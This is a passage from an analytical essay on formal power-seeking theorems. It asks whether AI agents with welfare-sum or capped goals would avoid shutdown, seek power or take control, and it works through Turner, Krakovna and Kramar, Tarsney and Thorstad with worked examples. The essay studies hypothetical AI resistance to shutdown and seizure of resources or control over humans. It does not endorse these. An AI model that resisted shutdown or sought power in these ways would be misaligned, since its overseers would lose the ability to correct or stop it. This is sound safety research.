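Under anonymity, swapping Ann's and Bob's welfare makes a world no better or worse, yet adding the swapped world changes the count. Suppose Ann has 5 and Bob 15 in the first alternative, and the AI could also bring about a world in which Ann has 15 and Bob 5. Staying on can now lead to three worlds, with totals of 20, 20 and 0, while shutdown leads to one with a total of 30. Of the 12 distinct ways to distribute these four totals among the worlds, nine favour staying on and three favour shutdown. The extra world has raised the majority for staying on from 2:1 to 3:1, although the welfare sum itself still favours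 shutdown.

### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that facts about permuted values are "motivationally inert", meaning that they are little or no guide to what an agent with the original values will do.

Thorstad's example uses an environment from Turner and colleagues' paper with eight states: a starting point, a shutdown state and two rooms of three states each. The agent values shutdown at 3, two states in the left room at 2 each, two states in the right room at 1 each, and the rest at 0, so it prefers to shut down. Swapping the values of shutdown and a state in the right room produces an agent that enters the right room, and a similar swap with the left room produces one that goes left. Thorstad replies that the original agent maximizes its own values and has no reason to act on rearranged versions of them.

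He suspects that people who cite the count are instead making a point about luck. On this reading, an agent that wants to shut down could easily have ended up with a rearranged version of its values, and most of those rearrangements favour avoiding shutdown. A slightly different design or training environment would have produced a more dangerous agent. Developers who train many such agents should then expect many of them to avoid shutdown.

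Thorstad disputes the claim that the agent could "easily" have had the other values. Turner and colleagues' 2021 model doesn't include training or learning of values, so it can't show how close one set of values is to another. His example is a choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. A different upbringing might have given him different values, but it isn't plausible that he could easily have had these two swapped.

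Adding options doesn't change this. Suppose he could also blackmail her, which he values at −150, or murder her, which he values at −500. Of the 24 ways to assign these four values to the four acts, 18 make some crime the best choice. But having two more crimes available hardly makes him more likely to have been born or raised a criminal.

The robbery case is a good objection to treating every rearrangement as equally likely, but it doesn't show that AI systems will acquire decent values. For that, Thorstad argues that a superintelligent agent would need far less than perfect moral learning and training data to conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. Part of his evidence is a conversation with GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best language model. When he asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up a search for a cancer cure,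 it refused and gave moral reasons. This shows that the model can recognize a monstrous plan when someone describes it, but it is weak evidence about how a much more capable system would act when pursuing a goal of its own.

The luck reading is irrelevant to a known welfare maximizer because we already know its values. Thorstad's optimism about moral learning doesn't apply either. An agent whose values are a welfare sum would do whatever led to the most welfare, whether that was shutting down or disempowering humanity. Thorstad's objection removes an argument that such an agent would avoid shutdown, but it doesn't show that the agent would accept it.

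### Dreamland

Thorstad also criticizes how the theorems count outcomes. In his second case, he replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states. The agent can move from any state in Dreamland to any other in one step, but it can never leave. Each state stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room. The same theorem that showed most goals favour the rooms over shutdown then shows that most goals favour Dreamland over the rooms, at every discount rate. The factory with three handover procedures was a small version of this case.

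Thorstad presents the case as a dilemma for defenders of the theorems. They could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then designers could easily fix the danger by teaching AI systems about Dreamland. Alternatively, they could say that a sophisticated agent would realize that the dream states are all much alike and would value them similarly. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this answer, but he points out that it abandons the counting argument. If an agent would treat a large network of dream states much as it treats one shutdown state, then the fact that shutdown is a single state gives little reason to expect the agent to avoid it.

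Defenders might still avoid the second horn of the dilemma if they had a principled way to decide when two outcomes are different. Many people's goals would depend on differences between the endings available to a surviving Pac-Man, such as the score, but not on the number of sheep counted. But this judgement relies on information about which goals are likely, and the orbit count was supposed to work without that information.

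Under a welfare sum, a difference between two worlds matters only if their totals differ. Suppose that counting sheep involves no welfare, and that in the earlier example shutdown now leads to a total of 20 and the alternatives to 30 and 0. Staying on is then best for four of the six members of the welfare sum's orbit, including the welfare sum itself. Now suppose shutdown is divided into ten permanent dream states, each with a total of 20. There are 132 ways to distribute the twelve numbers. In 110 of them, the 30 falls on a dream state and the best choice is to enter Dreamland. In the other 22, the best choice is to stay out. The split has gone from two to one for staying on to five to one for Dreamland, but the welfare maximizer still stays on because 30 is more than 20.

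This makes Dreamland useless as a safety measure for a known welfare maximizer. To attract one, designers would have to put more welfare in Dreamland, and adding states with the same welfare would have no effect.

### Ignorance of the goal and mistakes in specifying it

Turner and colleagues write that someone who lacks prior information should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking under their conditions. They do not suppose that designers pick goals at random. The count instead represents a forecaster's ignorance of the goal, and the one-member orbits described earlier make this idea precise. The forecaster is assumed to have no more reason to expect a high value on one state than on another. That is a strong assumption even for an AI whose goal is unknown, since developers try to build systems that do what people want. For an AI whose goal is known to be a welfare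 sum, the assumption is false.

Their second reply doesn't depend on complete ignorance. They grant that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but warn that it may be hard to find the members of an orbit that do not encourage harmful power-seeking. A team might intend to give an AI a welfare sum but write down something else. The worry is reasonable, but a permutation is a poor model of such a mistake. A team that tries to measure welfare is more likely to get each world's total somewhat wrong than to swap the totals of two very different worlds.

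With errors of that kind, the size of the gap between outcomes matters. In the original example, shutdown has a total of 30 and the best alternative has 20, so shutdown still gets the highest rating if each rating is off by less than 5. The number of alternatives can also matter, though for a different reason than in the theorems. Suppose the team correctly rates shutdown at 30. Every alternative has a true total of 20, but its rating has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 4. A single alternative has about a 0.6% chance of being rated above 30. The chance that at least one is rated above 30 is about 46% with 100 alternatives and about 99.8% with 1,000. If any is, an AI that maximizes the ratings would stay on and bring about the alternative the team had overrated most.

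This explains why extra options seem harmless in the robbery case but not in general. The gap between helping the old lady and robbing her is 101 points, and no ordinary error in a decent person's values would close it, even if there were thirty crimes available instead of three. A larger set of options does make a bad choice more likely when the gap is small compared with the errors and the errors are independent. That conclusion depends on an assumption about the size and pattern of errors, which can't be derived from permutations.

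The argument about errors applies to an AI whose designers *meant* to give it a welfare sum as its goal. If the AI is known to have $W$ itself as its goal, the designers made no such error. The AI may still misjudge how much welfare an action would produce, and the same arithmetic would then apply to its estimates.

### Goals built from features

Another response is to drop the assumption that every rearrangement of rewards is a possible goal. Designers of real systems seldom choose a reward for each state separately. They reward features, such as points scored or items collected, so a state's reward depends on which features it has. One can then permute the feature weights rather than the states. But this narrows the class of goals, and Tarsney notes that results that rest on substantial assumptions about an agent's goals give only limited support to Bostrom's claim about a wide range of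 goals.

Turner and Tadepalli apply the idea to Montezuma's Revenge, where the player can collect keys, swords, torches and amulets. Each item the player holds at the end of an episode adds a fixed amount to the reward, so a goal is a list of four weights, one for each kind of item. Suppose a learning algorithm can explore the first room, which has a key but no sword, and three neighbouring rooms, which have a sword. Turner and Tadepalli argue that if the trained player stays in the first room, the key must have a higher weight than the sword. Swapping the two weights would send the player out to fetch the sword.

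The argument assumes that all the weights are positive and different. If they were all negative, the player would do best to finish with nothing, which it can do without leaving the first room. Swapping one negative weight for another would not change that. A conclusion about most weights therefore depends on which weights designers might plausibly choose.

Defenders can also use features to answer Dreamland. If a goal depends only on certain features, all states that share those features have the same value, so splitting one state into thousands adds no outcomes that matter. But the result then depends on the choice of features, as it previously depended on the count of states.

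Whether this version applies to a welfare sum depends on the features. Suppose the only features are total welfare and the number of paperclips. A welfare sum gives them weights of 1 and 0, and swapping the weights produces a paperclip count. Someone might specify this goal, unlike most of the permuted goals in the six-row table, but it is no longer a welfare sum. If the shutdown world has the most welfare and one of the alternatives has the most paperclips, the welfare sum favours shutdown, while the paperclip count, the other goal in its orbit, favours staying on.

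The situation changes if the features are the welfare levels of individual people. A goal then gives each person a weight, and a welfare sum gives everyone the same weight. Permuting equal weights changes nothing, which is the property called anonymity, so the welfare sum is the only member of its orbit. A theorem that covered all weightings of people would have to hold for the welfare sum itself, and it would be valid to infer a claim about the welfare sum from the claim about the class.

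To meet the theorem's conditions, staying on would have to offer a copy of every outcome that shutdown offers, with the same welfare levels held by different people. If shutdown gives Ann 20 and Bob 10, staying on would have to include a world where Ann has 10 and Bob has 20. The welfare sum could not then favour shutdown, because staying on would offer a total at least as high, which simple addition shows without a theorem. In the original example the condition fails, since neither alternative has a total of 30. A goal that counts only Ann's welfare favours shutdown there, by 20 to 5, and a goal that counts only Bob's favours staying on, by 15 to 10. Those two goals form an evenly split orbit, while the welfare sum is alone in its orbit and favours shutdown.

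### Goals compatible with training

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) is the most developed attempt to connect the theorems to trained systems. It considers only goals that fit an agent's behaviour in training. This "training-compatible goal set" contains every reward function for which the trained agent's actions in the training states are optimal.

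In the game CoinRun, the training levels always had the coin at the far end, so the agent's training behaviour fit both a goal of reaching the coin and a goal of reaching the end of the level. When testers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

The proof relies on training leaving the rewards of unvisited states open. Suppose the agent reaches a new state where it can shut down or continue, and where every state it could go on to is also new. Swapping the rewards of two unvisited states does not change any reward the agent received in training, so Krakovna and Kramar conclude that the resulting goal is still in the training-compatible set. This step requires that the unvisited states were unavailable during training, or at least unattractive under the new rewards. Otherwise, a large reward on one of them could have made it optimal to go there. With $\Theta$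 as the training-compatible set, this satisfies Turner and Tadepalli's requirement that permuted parameters stay in $\Theta$.

In this model, the agent collects the reward for shutdown once, whereas it can return to some other states again and again. Let $V$ be the discounted number of visits that the agent can make to such a repeatable state. If shutdown is optimal, then

$$r(\text{shutdown}) \;\geq\; V \cdot r(\text{repeatable})$$

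When a goal favours shutdown and $V$ is greater than 1 for a repeatable state, Krakovna and Kramar infer that shutdown must have a higher reward than that state. If the two rewards were swapped, the agent could collect the higher one repeatedly, so shutting down would no longer be optimal. If there are $n$ such states, each goal that favours shutdown has $n$ swapped versions that don't, so at least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals favour avoiding shutdown.

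In the factory, suppose START and everything after it are new to the machine. Each workshop is repeatable, and the machine reaches it one step later than it would reach OFF, so $V = \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. This exceeds 1 when $\gamma$ is above 1/2, so $n$ is then 2 and the majority is at least two-thirds. A third workshop one step further away would count only when $\gamma$ is above about 0.62, and the majority would then be at least three-quarters. More patient agents therefore have more repeatable states that count.

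Krakovna and Kramar list the simplifying assumptions they would like later work to relax. They assume that the agent learns a goal, that training selects this goal at random from those compatible with training, that the states and actions are finite, that rewards are never negative, that the discount rate is high, and that no training state is reachable from the new state.

The assumption that training selects a goal at random is the hardest of these to accept, and the paper's own example, CoinRun, counts against it. The compatible set for CoinRun contains the two simple goals, but also a huge number that put arbitrary values on unfamiliar levels. If training drew uniformly from this set, an agent would rarely run purposefully to the end of the level. The CoinRun agent did, which suggests that training favours simple continuations of what worked before. Thorstad adds that the range of mistaken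 generalizations should narrow as systems become more capable and train in more varied environments. He may be right, but a simple continuation can still be wrong, as it was in CoinRun.

This result is relevant to an AI trained to maximize welfare. Suppose the developers reward it according to total welfare in familiar situations, and it behaves perfectly there. Its learned goal might be $W$, or a goal that agrees with $W$ in training but gives quite different values to worlds the AI has never encountered. Under Krakovna and Kramar's assumptions, most of the goals compatible with its training favour avoiding shutdown in a new situation. But if we know that the AI's goal is $W$ in unfamiliar worlds too, we already know which of the compatible goals it has. Swapping the values of two unfamiliar worlds with different welfare totals would produce a goal that we know the AI doesn't have.

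Anyone who uses this model for a welfare sum also has to set the shutdown reward to everyone's total discounted welfare from then on, because the agent collects that reward only once. Suppose that welfare would be 30 per step after shutdown and 20 per step if the AI stayed on, with $\gamma$ at 0.9. The discounted totals are 300 and 200, so shutdown gives the higher welfare sum. If the modeller enters 30 instead of 300 as the shutdown reward, the AI appears to favour staying on only because the model counts a single step of welfare after shutdown.

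## Welfare sums and capped goals under the same theorems

The "most" inequality leaves out ties, so how a welfare sum compares with a capped goal depends on how many ties the cap creates and how the agent breaks them.

### Bounded goals and capped goals

Someone who proposes a limited goal for an AI could have several properties in mind. A goal is bounded if its value never exceeds some fixed number. It is capped if it reaches its highest value at some finite level and stays there. It has diminishing returns if each further unit adds less value than the one before. Four ways of valuing $n$ paperclips show that these properties can come apart:

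| Value of $n$ paperclips | Bounded? | Capped? | Diminishing returns? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $n$ | no | no | no |
| $\sqrt{n}$ | no | no | yes |
| $1-(1/2)^n$ | yes | no | yes |
| the smaller of $n$ and 32 | yes | yes | not until the cap |

An agent with the goal $1-(1/2)^n$ can never score more than 1, but it always prefers one more paperclip. Satisficing is not in the table because it is a rule for choosing that an agent could combine with any of the four goals.

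In a model with finitely many outcomes, every goal is bounded, because a finite list of numbers has a largest member. Tarsney uses this fact to put all utilities on a scale from 0 to 1. The three worlds with total welfare of 30, 20 and 0 have values of 1, 2/3 and 0 on this scale, and a welfare maximizer would make the same choices as before, including choices between gambles. Boundedness therefore can't explain any difference between welfare sums and capped goals in these models. A cap set above the highest total in the model makes no difference.

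Diminishing returns don't affect the counts as long as the agent knows which outcome each choice leads to. The square roots of 30, 20 and 0 are in the same order as the totals, so the same world is best. Diminishing returns can matter once the agent has to gamble for power. A cap can change the counts even without a gamble, because it gives equal value to outcomes that previously differed in value.

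### Counting arrangements with ties

In the three-outcome version of Pac-Man, the values 10, 5 and 0 gave four arrangements that favour survival and two that favour death. Capping the values at 5 leaves 5, 5 and 0, which have only three distinct arrangements:

| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 | tie |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | tie |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | survive |

One arrangement strictly favours survival, none strictly favours death, and two are ties. The cap turned both goals that favoured death into ties, along with two of the four that favoured survival.

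Whether this counts as an improvement depends on the measure. The share of arrangements that strictly favour survival has fallen from two-thirds to one-third. But among arrangements without a tie, the share that favour survival has risen from two-thirds to all of them. Because none favours death, the capped goal satisfies Turner and Tadepalli's inequality for any ratio. They also prove that when the ratio is $n$ to 1, survival is at least as good as death in at least $n/(n+1)$ of the arrangements. Survival is at least as good as death in all three capped arrangements, though in two of them the outcomes tie.

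The count generalizes to $n$ permanent outcomes, where one is shutdown and the agent can reach any of the others by continuing. Let $k$ of the outcomes have the capped value, where $k$ is at least 2. Shutdown is never strictly better than continuing, however the values are assigned. If we assign them at random, shutdown gets the capped value with probability $k/n$, and the agent is indifferent because at least one other outcome has the same value. With probability $1-k/n$, shutdown falls below the cap, and continuing is strictly better because the agent can reach every capped outcome that way.

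When outcomes are certain, a cap that at least two outcomes reach can remove a reason to avoid shutdown or a reason to shut down, but it can't create a reason to shut down. In the earlier example, the shutdown world had a total welfare of 30 and the alternatives had 20 and 0, so the welfare maximizer chose to shut down. With a cap at 20, the agent is indifferent between shutting down and bringing about the first alternative.

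If the shutdown world had 20 and the best alternative 30, the same cap would remove the agent's reason to stay on. If the shutdown world had only 10, the agent would still have a reason to stay on, because it could not reach the cap otherwise. So a designer who hopes a cap will make an AI accept shutdown needs the world after shutdown to reach the cap.

### What an indifferent agent does

Suppose 50 of 100 outcomes are at the cap. Shutdown is strictly worse than continuing in half of the arrangements and ties with it in the other half, so how often the agent shuts down depends on how it breaks ties.

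It might pick one of the capped outcomes at random and then do whatever leads there. In the tied arrangements, shutdown is one of 50 capped outcomes, so the agent picks it 2% of the time. Over all arrangements, it shuts down

$$\frac{50}{100}\times\frac{1}{50} = 1\%$$

of the time. A maximizer with a single best outcome among 100 also shuts down in 1% of arrangements. The number of capped outcomes cancels, so with this rule a cap has no effect on the average.

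Tarsney uses a different rule, in which an indifferent agent chooses at random between its available actions. If the actions are "comply" and "continue", the agent complies in half of the tied arrangements, or 25% of all arrangements. An agent that always complies in a tie would shut down in 50% of all arrangements.

| Outcomes at the highest value, out of 100 | Picks a best outcome at random | Picks a best action at random | Complies in a tie |
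|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| 50 | 1% | 25% | 50% |
| 90 | 1% | 45% | 90% |

Most of the safety benefit in the last column comes from the tie-breaking rule. The cap creates ties, but the agent complies when options tie only because someone has also given it a disposition to comply. That disposition is fragile, because it has no effect unless the tie is exact. Suppose an AI's goal is welfare capped at 100, plus a thousandth of a unit for each paperclip. Two worlds at the cap then tie only if they contain the same number of paperclips. The AI would refuse to shut down if refusing produced one extra paperclip, provided that refusing did not lower capped welfare and carried no other risk.

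Like the uncapped counts, these averages don't describe an agent whose goal and outcomes are known. For such an agent, the tie-breaking rule matters only if shutdown reaches the cap.

### Why satisficers favour the larger set

Turner and Tadepalli prove that satisficers also tend to seek power, which may seem odd for agents that accept anything good enough. The explanation lies in how they model satisficing. Their satisficer sets a threshold $t$ and picks at random from all the options with an expected utility of at least $t$. The probability that it ends up in a set of outcomes $X$ is

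$$P(X) = \frac{\text{number of acceptable options in } X}{\text{number of acceptable options in total}}$$

With the uncapped Pac-Man values of 10, 5 and 0, the threshold has a surprising effect on the count:

| Threshold | Survival more likely | Equally likely | Death more likely | Average chance of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |

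At a threshold of 7, only the outcome worth 10 is acceptable, so the satisficer behaves like a maximizer. At 3, it accepts two outcomes. If one of them is death, it picks death half the time and a fruit the other half. At 0, it accepts all three outcomes and survives two times out of three under every arrangement. The least demanding satisficer therefore tends to survive most consistently. Averaged equally over all arrangements, the chance of death is the same at every threshold, because each outcome is equally likely to be selected.

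The middle row matches the capped count, with each capped arrangement appearing twice. Turner and Tadepalli use this threshold in their worked example and write beneath it that two-thirds of the arrangements strictly favour survival. Their figures show that two of the six do, and the other four are tied. The slip doesn't affect the theorem, which ignores ties.

The swapping argument works for this rule because swapping the values of death and the cherry also swaps their chances of being chosen. A satisficer of this kind has no use for more power. It usually survives because it picks its destination at random and most destinations require survival.

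Picking an outcome at random is a strong assumption. Turner and Tadepalli compare it to driving to a random place rather than turning the steering wheel at random. A satisficer could instead consider plans one at a time and take the first acceptable one. If it always considered complying with shutdown first, it would shut down whenever shutdown met the threshold. In the 100-outcome example, with 50 acceptable outcomes, it would shut down in half of the arrangements instead of 1%.

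A more general theorem in the same appendix covers every rule whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of the available options, provided the larger set contains copies of the smaller one. It does not cover a rule that considers compliance first, or complies in a tie, because such a rule also uses the information that one of the options is shutdown. With the capped Pac-Man values, an agent that breaks ties in favour of death dies in two arrangements and survives in one, which reverses the majority.

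Turner and Tadepalli also cover quantilizers, which choose at random from a top fraction of their options, such as the best 10%. The proof assumes that all options start with equal probability, so it would not apply if a designer gave extra probability to options that a cooperative person would choose.

Satisficing and capping also differ in how they treat risk. Suppose a gamble has equal chances of an outcome worth 10 and an outcome worth 0. Its expected value is 5, so a satisficer with a threshold of 5 finds it as acceptable as a certain 5. Under a goal capped at 5, the better outcome is worth only 5 and the gamble's expected value is 2.5, so a maximizer with that goal would take the certain 5.

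### Random agents

In Tarsney's model, an agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events until it reaches one of at least three final outcomes. The agent maximizes expected utility, and its utility function rates only these outcomes, so rewards do not accumulate over time. Each strategy the agent could follow from a position in the tree produces a lottery, meaning a probability distribution over final outcomes. The agent may also randomize between strategies. Its power at a position depends on which lotteries it can produce from there.

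He represents ignorance of the agent's goal by drawing its utility function at random, subject to three conditions. Swapping the utilities of different outcomes must not change a utility function's probability. Every region of utility functions with positive volume must have positive probability. Goals that rate all outcomes equally must have zero probability. He calls the result a random agent. The conditions allow capped goals, and even a distribution that puts nearly all its probability on them.

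Under Proposition 1, a random agent choosing between two positions is strictly more likely to choose the stronger one, which offers every lottery that the weaker does and at least one more. The proof first notes that the agent never strictly prefers the weaker position, because anything it could do there it could also do in the stronger one. It then uses the geometrical fact that, for any lottery outside the weaker position's set, some utility function rates that lottery above everything in the set, as do all utility functions close enough to that one. Together these utility functions have a positive probability, and an agent with any of them strictly prefers the stronger position.

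The tendency to seek power may be only slight if capped goals are common. Suppose the weaker position lets the agent choose outcome 1 or 2, and the stronger position adds outcome 3. If each outcome's utility is an independent random number between 0 and 1, outcome 3 is best a third of the time. Otherwise, the agent is indifferent between the positions and tosses a coin, so overall it chooses the stronger one with probability 2/3.

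Now suppose that 99% of the probability is on capped goals that rate two of the three outcomes at 1 and the other at 0, with each pair equally likely. At least one of outcomes 1 and 2 is always at the cap, so all these agents toss a coin. If the remaining 1% is on the earlier random goals, the probability of choosing the stronger position is about 50.2%. That is strictly more than half, as Proposition 1 requires, but would be little help in predicting behaviour.

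The easy part of the proof holds even when the goal is known. An expected-utility maximizer never strictly prefers one position to another that offers all the same lotteries and more, whether it maximizes a welfare sum or a capped goal. In this respect, Tarsney's result avoids the main problem with counting permutations.

In exchange, Proposition 1 requires a demanding assumption about the environment. Tarsney applies it to survival by supposing that an agent that stays on could get the same lottery as one that shuts down by doing nothing. In the three-world example, neither alternative to shutdown has a total welfare of 30, so the proposition doesn't apply, and the welfare maximizer prefers to shut down. Doing nothing may also have different effects from shutting down. If a machine refuses to shut down and sits idle, its operators will probably spend their time trying to stop it. Tarsney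 accepts that real options rarely satisfy the condition, because most choices give up some possibilities to gain others.

### Where a guaranteed cap matters

Proposition 2 reaches a stronger conclusion under a stronger condition, that each lottery in the weaker position lies in the interior of the stronger position's set. The stronger position then offers each of those lotteries and every small adjustment to it, including a slight shift of probability from any outcome to any other. An agent that prefers some outcomes to others can always gain from such a shift, so a random agent chooses the stronger position with probability 1. The argument works for every non-uniform utility function, capped or not.

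Suppose a factory could end the year with too few paperclips, exactly 32, or 40. A capped goal rates these outcomes at 0, 1 and 1. In the weaker position, their probabilities are 1%, 98% and 1%, which gives the capped goal an expected value of 0.99. In the stronger position, the agent can move half a percentage point from any outcome to any other. It can cut the risk of too few paperclips to 0.5%, which raises the expected value to 0.995. The capped agent strictly prefers more power here, and so would an agent whose goal is an uncapped count of paperclips.

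The result changes if the weaker position already guarantees the cap. Suppose the probabilities are 0%, 99% and 1%. The capped goal now has an expected value of 1, and no extra power can raise it. This doesn't contradict Proposition 2, because its interior condition fails. The probability of too few paperclips can't fall below zero, so the lottery is on the edge of the set of possible lotteries and can't be in the interior of any set of them.

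The condition also fails for the uncapped count, because it depends only on the lotteries, not on the goal. But the agent with the uncapped goal can still benefit from power. It expects 32.08 paperclips, and moving half a percentage point of probability from 32 to 40 raises this to 32.12. It would have nothing to gain only if it were guaranteed 40, whereas any guarantee of at least 32 is enough for the capped agent. A cap therefore makes it easier to reach a position where further power is useless, even though Proposition 2 applies to both capped and uncapped goals.

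The same reasoning applies to welfare. An AI with a capped welfare goal gains nothing from more power if humans can guarantee the capped level without the AI having that power. An AI with an uncapped welfare sum has more to gain unless it is already guaranteed the highest total that any reachable position offers.

### Relabelled lotteries

Proposition 3 relaxes the requirement that the stronger position contain the weaker one's lotteries. The stronger position only has to contain a copy of them with outcomes swapped, much as Turner and colleagues require a copy of the smaller set. A random agent is then at least as likely to choose the stronger position as the weaker one, but not necessarily more likely, even if the stronger position offers additional lotteries.

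Tarsney shows this with a choice between going up, which leads to a single lottery, and going down, which leads to a choice of two:

| Lottery | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Down, first choice | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Down, second choice | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Going down offers more power in this sense, because swapping outcomes 1 and 2 turns the only upper lottery into one of the two lower ones. But the agent should go up if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2, and down if it prefers outcome 2. A random agent is equally likely to have either preference.

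Capped goals split in the same way. If the cap makes outcomes 1 and 2 worth 1 and outcome 3 worth 0, every lottery is worth 5/6 and the agent is indifferent. If outcomes 1 and 3 are at the cap, going up is worth 2/3 and going down is worth at most 1/2. If outcomes 2 and 3 are at the cap, going up is worth 1/2 and going down is worth as much as 5/6. One of the three capped goals therefore strictly favours going up, the option with less power. In the Pac-Man count, no capped goal strictly favoured the option with less power, because every outcome there was certain.

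Proposition 3 depends on the symmetry of the random draw, so it can't be used to predict what an agent with a known goal will do. When their conditions hold, Propositions 1 and 2 are more useful for comparing a known welfare sum with a known capped goal.

### The agent that keeps checking

Bostrom's agent keeps checking its 32 paperclips because it can't be sure it has reached the cap. It is in the case with a 1% chance of too few paperclips, so staying on to check has some value.

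Tarsney's treatment of information explains why. Free information can add lotteries to an agent's options but can't remove any, because the agent can always ignore it and act as it would have anyway. A closely related theorem by the statistician I. J. Good shows that free information never has negative value for an expected-utility maximizer. Information has positive value only if some possible finding would change what the agent does. A check is useful to the paperclip maker because the paperclip maker could repair any fault it found. If it had no more wire, further checks would be worthless.

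Suppose the agent is 99% sure of success and each check finds and repairs 90% of any remaining faults. The probability of success rises to 99.9% after one check, 99.99% after two and 99.999% after three, gains of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.009 percentage points. All further checks combined can never bring the total gain above one percentage point.

Even a small downside can therefore give the agent a reason to stop checking. If each check has a 0.01% chance of ruining a paperclip beyond repair, the first two are worthwhile and the third is not. Large-scale checking would have larger downsides. An agent that seized a power station to run more tests would risk a conflict with humans in which someone might destroy the paperclips. Once the agent is 99.99% sure of success, that risk would have to be below 0.01% for the extra tests to be worthwhile. Bostrom's condition that using resources has no downside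 is therefore hard to meet, except perhaps for an agent so powerful that nobody could resist it.

The doubt also affects shutdown. The agent has a 99% chance of success if it shuts down before the first check and a 99.9% chance if it stays on for one safe check. The cap would have created a tie between two successful outcomes, but the doubt breaks that tie, and the agent strictly prefers to stay on. It would lose this preference if the staff carried out the same check after shutdown. A satisficer of the kind Turner and Tadepalli describe, with a threshold of 99%, would accept both options and pick each half the time.

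The paperclips in this example also last once the agent has made them. A goal that requires ongoing maintenance, such as keeping welfare above a set level for centuries, gives the agent a continuing reason to guard against future losses, and that reason depends on the agent's horizon.

### Different kinds of power

Tarsney's Proposition 5 relates the kind of power an agent wants to how easy the agent is to please. An easily pleased agent rates most outcomes close to the best, so it mainly wants the power to prevent the few bad ones. An agent that is hard to please, because it rates most outcomes close to the worst, wants the power to bring about the few good ones.

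In his example, an agent facing ten possible outcomes chooses between two positions. In the first, it can veto one outcome, which leaves the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/4, which leaves the others at 1/12 each. An agent that rates one outcome at 0 and the other nine at 1 gets an expected utility of 1 from the veto and 11/12 from the boost. An agent that rates one outcome at 1 and the others at 0 gets 1/9 from the veto and 1/4 from the boost.

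Capping a goal can change which kind of power an agent prefers. Suppose the ten outcomes have total welfare of 0, 1, 2, ..., 9. With the uncapped sum, vetoing the worst outcome gives an expected total of 5 and boosting the best gives 5.25, so the agent prefers the boost. If total welfare is capped at 5, the veto gives about 3.89 and the boost gives 3.75, so the agent prefers the veto.

Tarsney uses cases like this to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will choose. Whether the veto or the boost offers more power depends on what the agent wants. It is therefore misleading to say that welfare maximizers seek more or less power than agents with capped goals without specifying which power. Barrington's super-beneficiaries make the uncapped welfare sum an extreme case of a goal that is hard to satisfy. To an agent with this goal, a world with 100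 units of welfare is worth almost nothing compared with a world with 10 million, so the power to create the larger total matters far more than the power to prevent ordinary disasters.

The power to prevent bad outcomes can still be dangerous, because an agent might decide that the surest way to keep welfare from falling below a cap is to control everyone who could lower it. Tarsney argues that near-absolute power will tempt most expected-utility maximizers, since it includes every kind of power. He allows for exceptions if seeking power would greatly set back the agent's goals, or if the agent can already expect a very good result without it. With a low enough cap, a world that humans run competently could be such a result. Under an uncapped welfare sum, the same world could fall far short of what the agent might achieve by taking control.

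## Where the formal models add things up

A welfare sum adds up welfare across people and time. Several power-seeking theorems also contain sums, but these run over time steps or regions of space, and none runs over people. The sums therefore don't show that the theorems were designed for goals that sum welfare.

### Sums over time

Tarsney calls the rewards in Turner and colleagues' discounted sum "time-separable", meaning that what one day adds to the total doesn't depend on what happens on other days. He considers this a fairly specific assumption about final goals. The assumption specifies how days combine, but not how different people's welfare combines within a day.

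Suppose that an AI can choose between two plans for Ann and Bob. If they take turns, Ann has 10 units of welfare and Bob has none on the first day, and they swap on the second. If they share, each has 4 units on both days. Ignoring discounting, four goals rate the plans as follows:

| Goal | Take turns | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Total welfare, added over days | 20 | 16 |
| Total welfare each day up to a cap of 8, added over days | 16 | 16 |
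| Welfare of whoever is worse off that day, added over days | 0 | 8 |
| Welfare over both days of whoever is worse off overall | 10 | 8 |

All but the last goal fit the model because they give each day a number and add up the numbers. A count of the paperclips made each day would fit too. Only the goal in the top row is a welfare sum.

The goal in the bottom row doesn't fit. If Ann has 10 and Bob has none on both days, the person who is worse off overall has nothing, and the same is true if their positions are reversed. A daily reward would therefore have to rate the two kinds of day equally. But then it would rate taking turns no higher than giving everything to one person, although taking turns leaves each person with 10 in total. To express this goal, the state would have to record how much welfare each person has had so far.

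Total welfare needs no such record because the order of addition doesn't matter:

$$\sum_{\text{days}} \sum_{\text{people}} w \;=\; \sum_{\text{people}} \sum_{\text{days}} w$$

This assumes that a person's lifetime welfare is the sum of their daily welfare. If a life that improves were better than one with the same days in reverse order, the model's states would have to record the past even when the goal is total welfare.

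A sum over time can also make a capped goal open-ended. With the daily cap of 8, a thousand days can be worth 8,000, and another good day always adds something, so an agent with this goal never finishes.

### Ten good days, then nothing more counts

A cap on the whole history has a different effect. Suppose an AI makes each day good while it is on. It starts on, and every night it can stay on or shut down permanently. Its goal is to bring about ten good days, after which nothing more counts.

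No reward on the states ON and OFF expresses this goal. Compare shutting down after $n$ days with shutting down after $n+1$. The two histories differ only on one day, so the difference in their values is

$$\gamma^n\,[R(\text{ON}) - R(\text{OFF})]$$

The difference must be positive when $n$ is 9, because the tenth good day counts, and zero when $n$ is 10, because the eleventh doesn't. These can't both be true, because the number in brackets is the same in each case and $\gamma$ is above zero.

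The solution is to add a counter to the state. Let ON₀ mean that the AI is on and there have been no earlier good days, ON₁ that there has been one, and so on up to ON₁₀, which covers ten or more. The reward is 1 in states ON₀ to ON₉ and 0 everywhere else. A discounting agent with this goal stays on for ten days and then doesn't care what happens.

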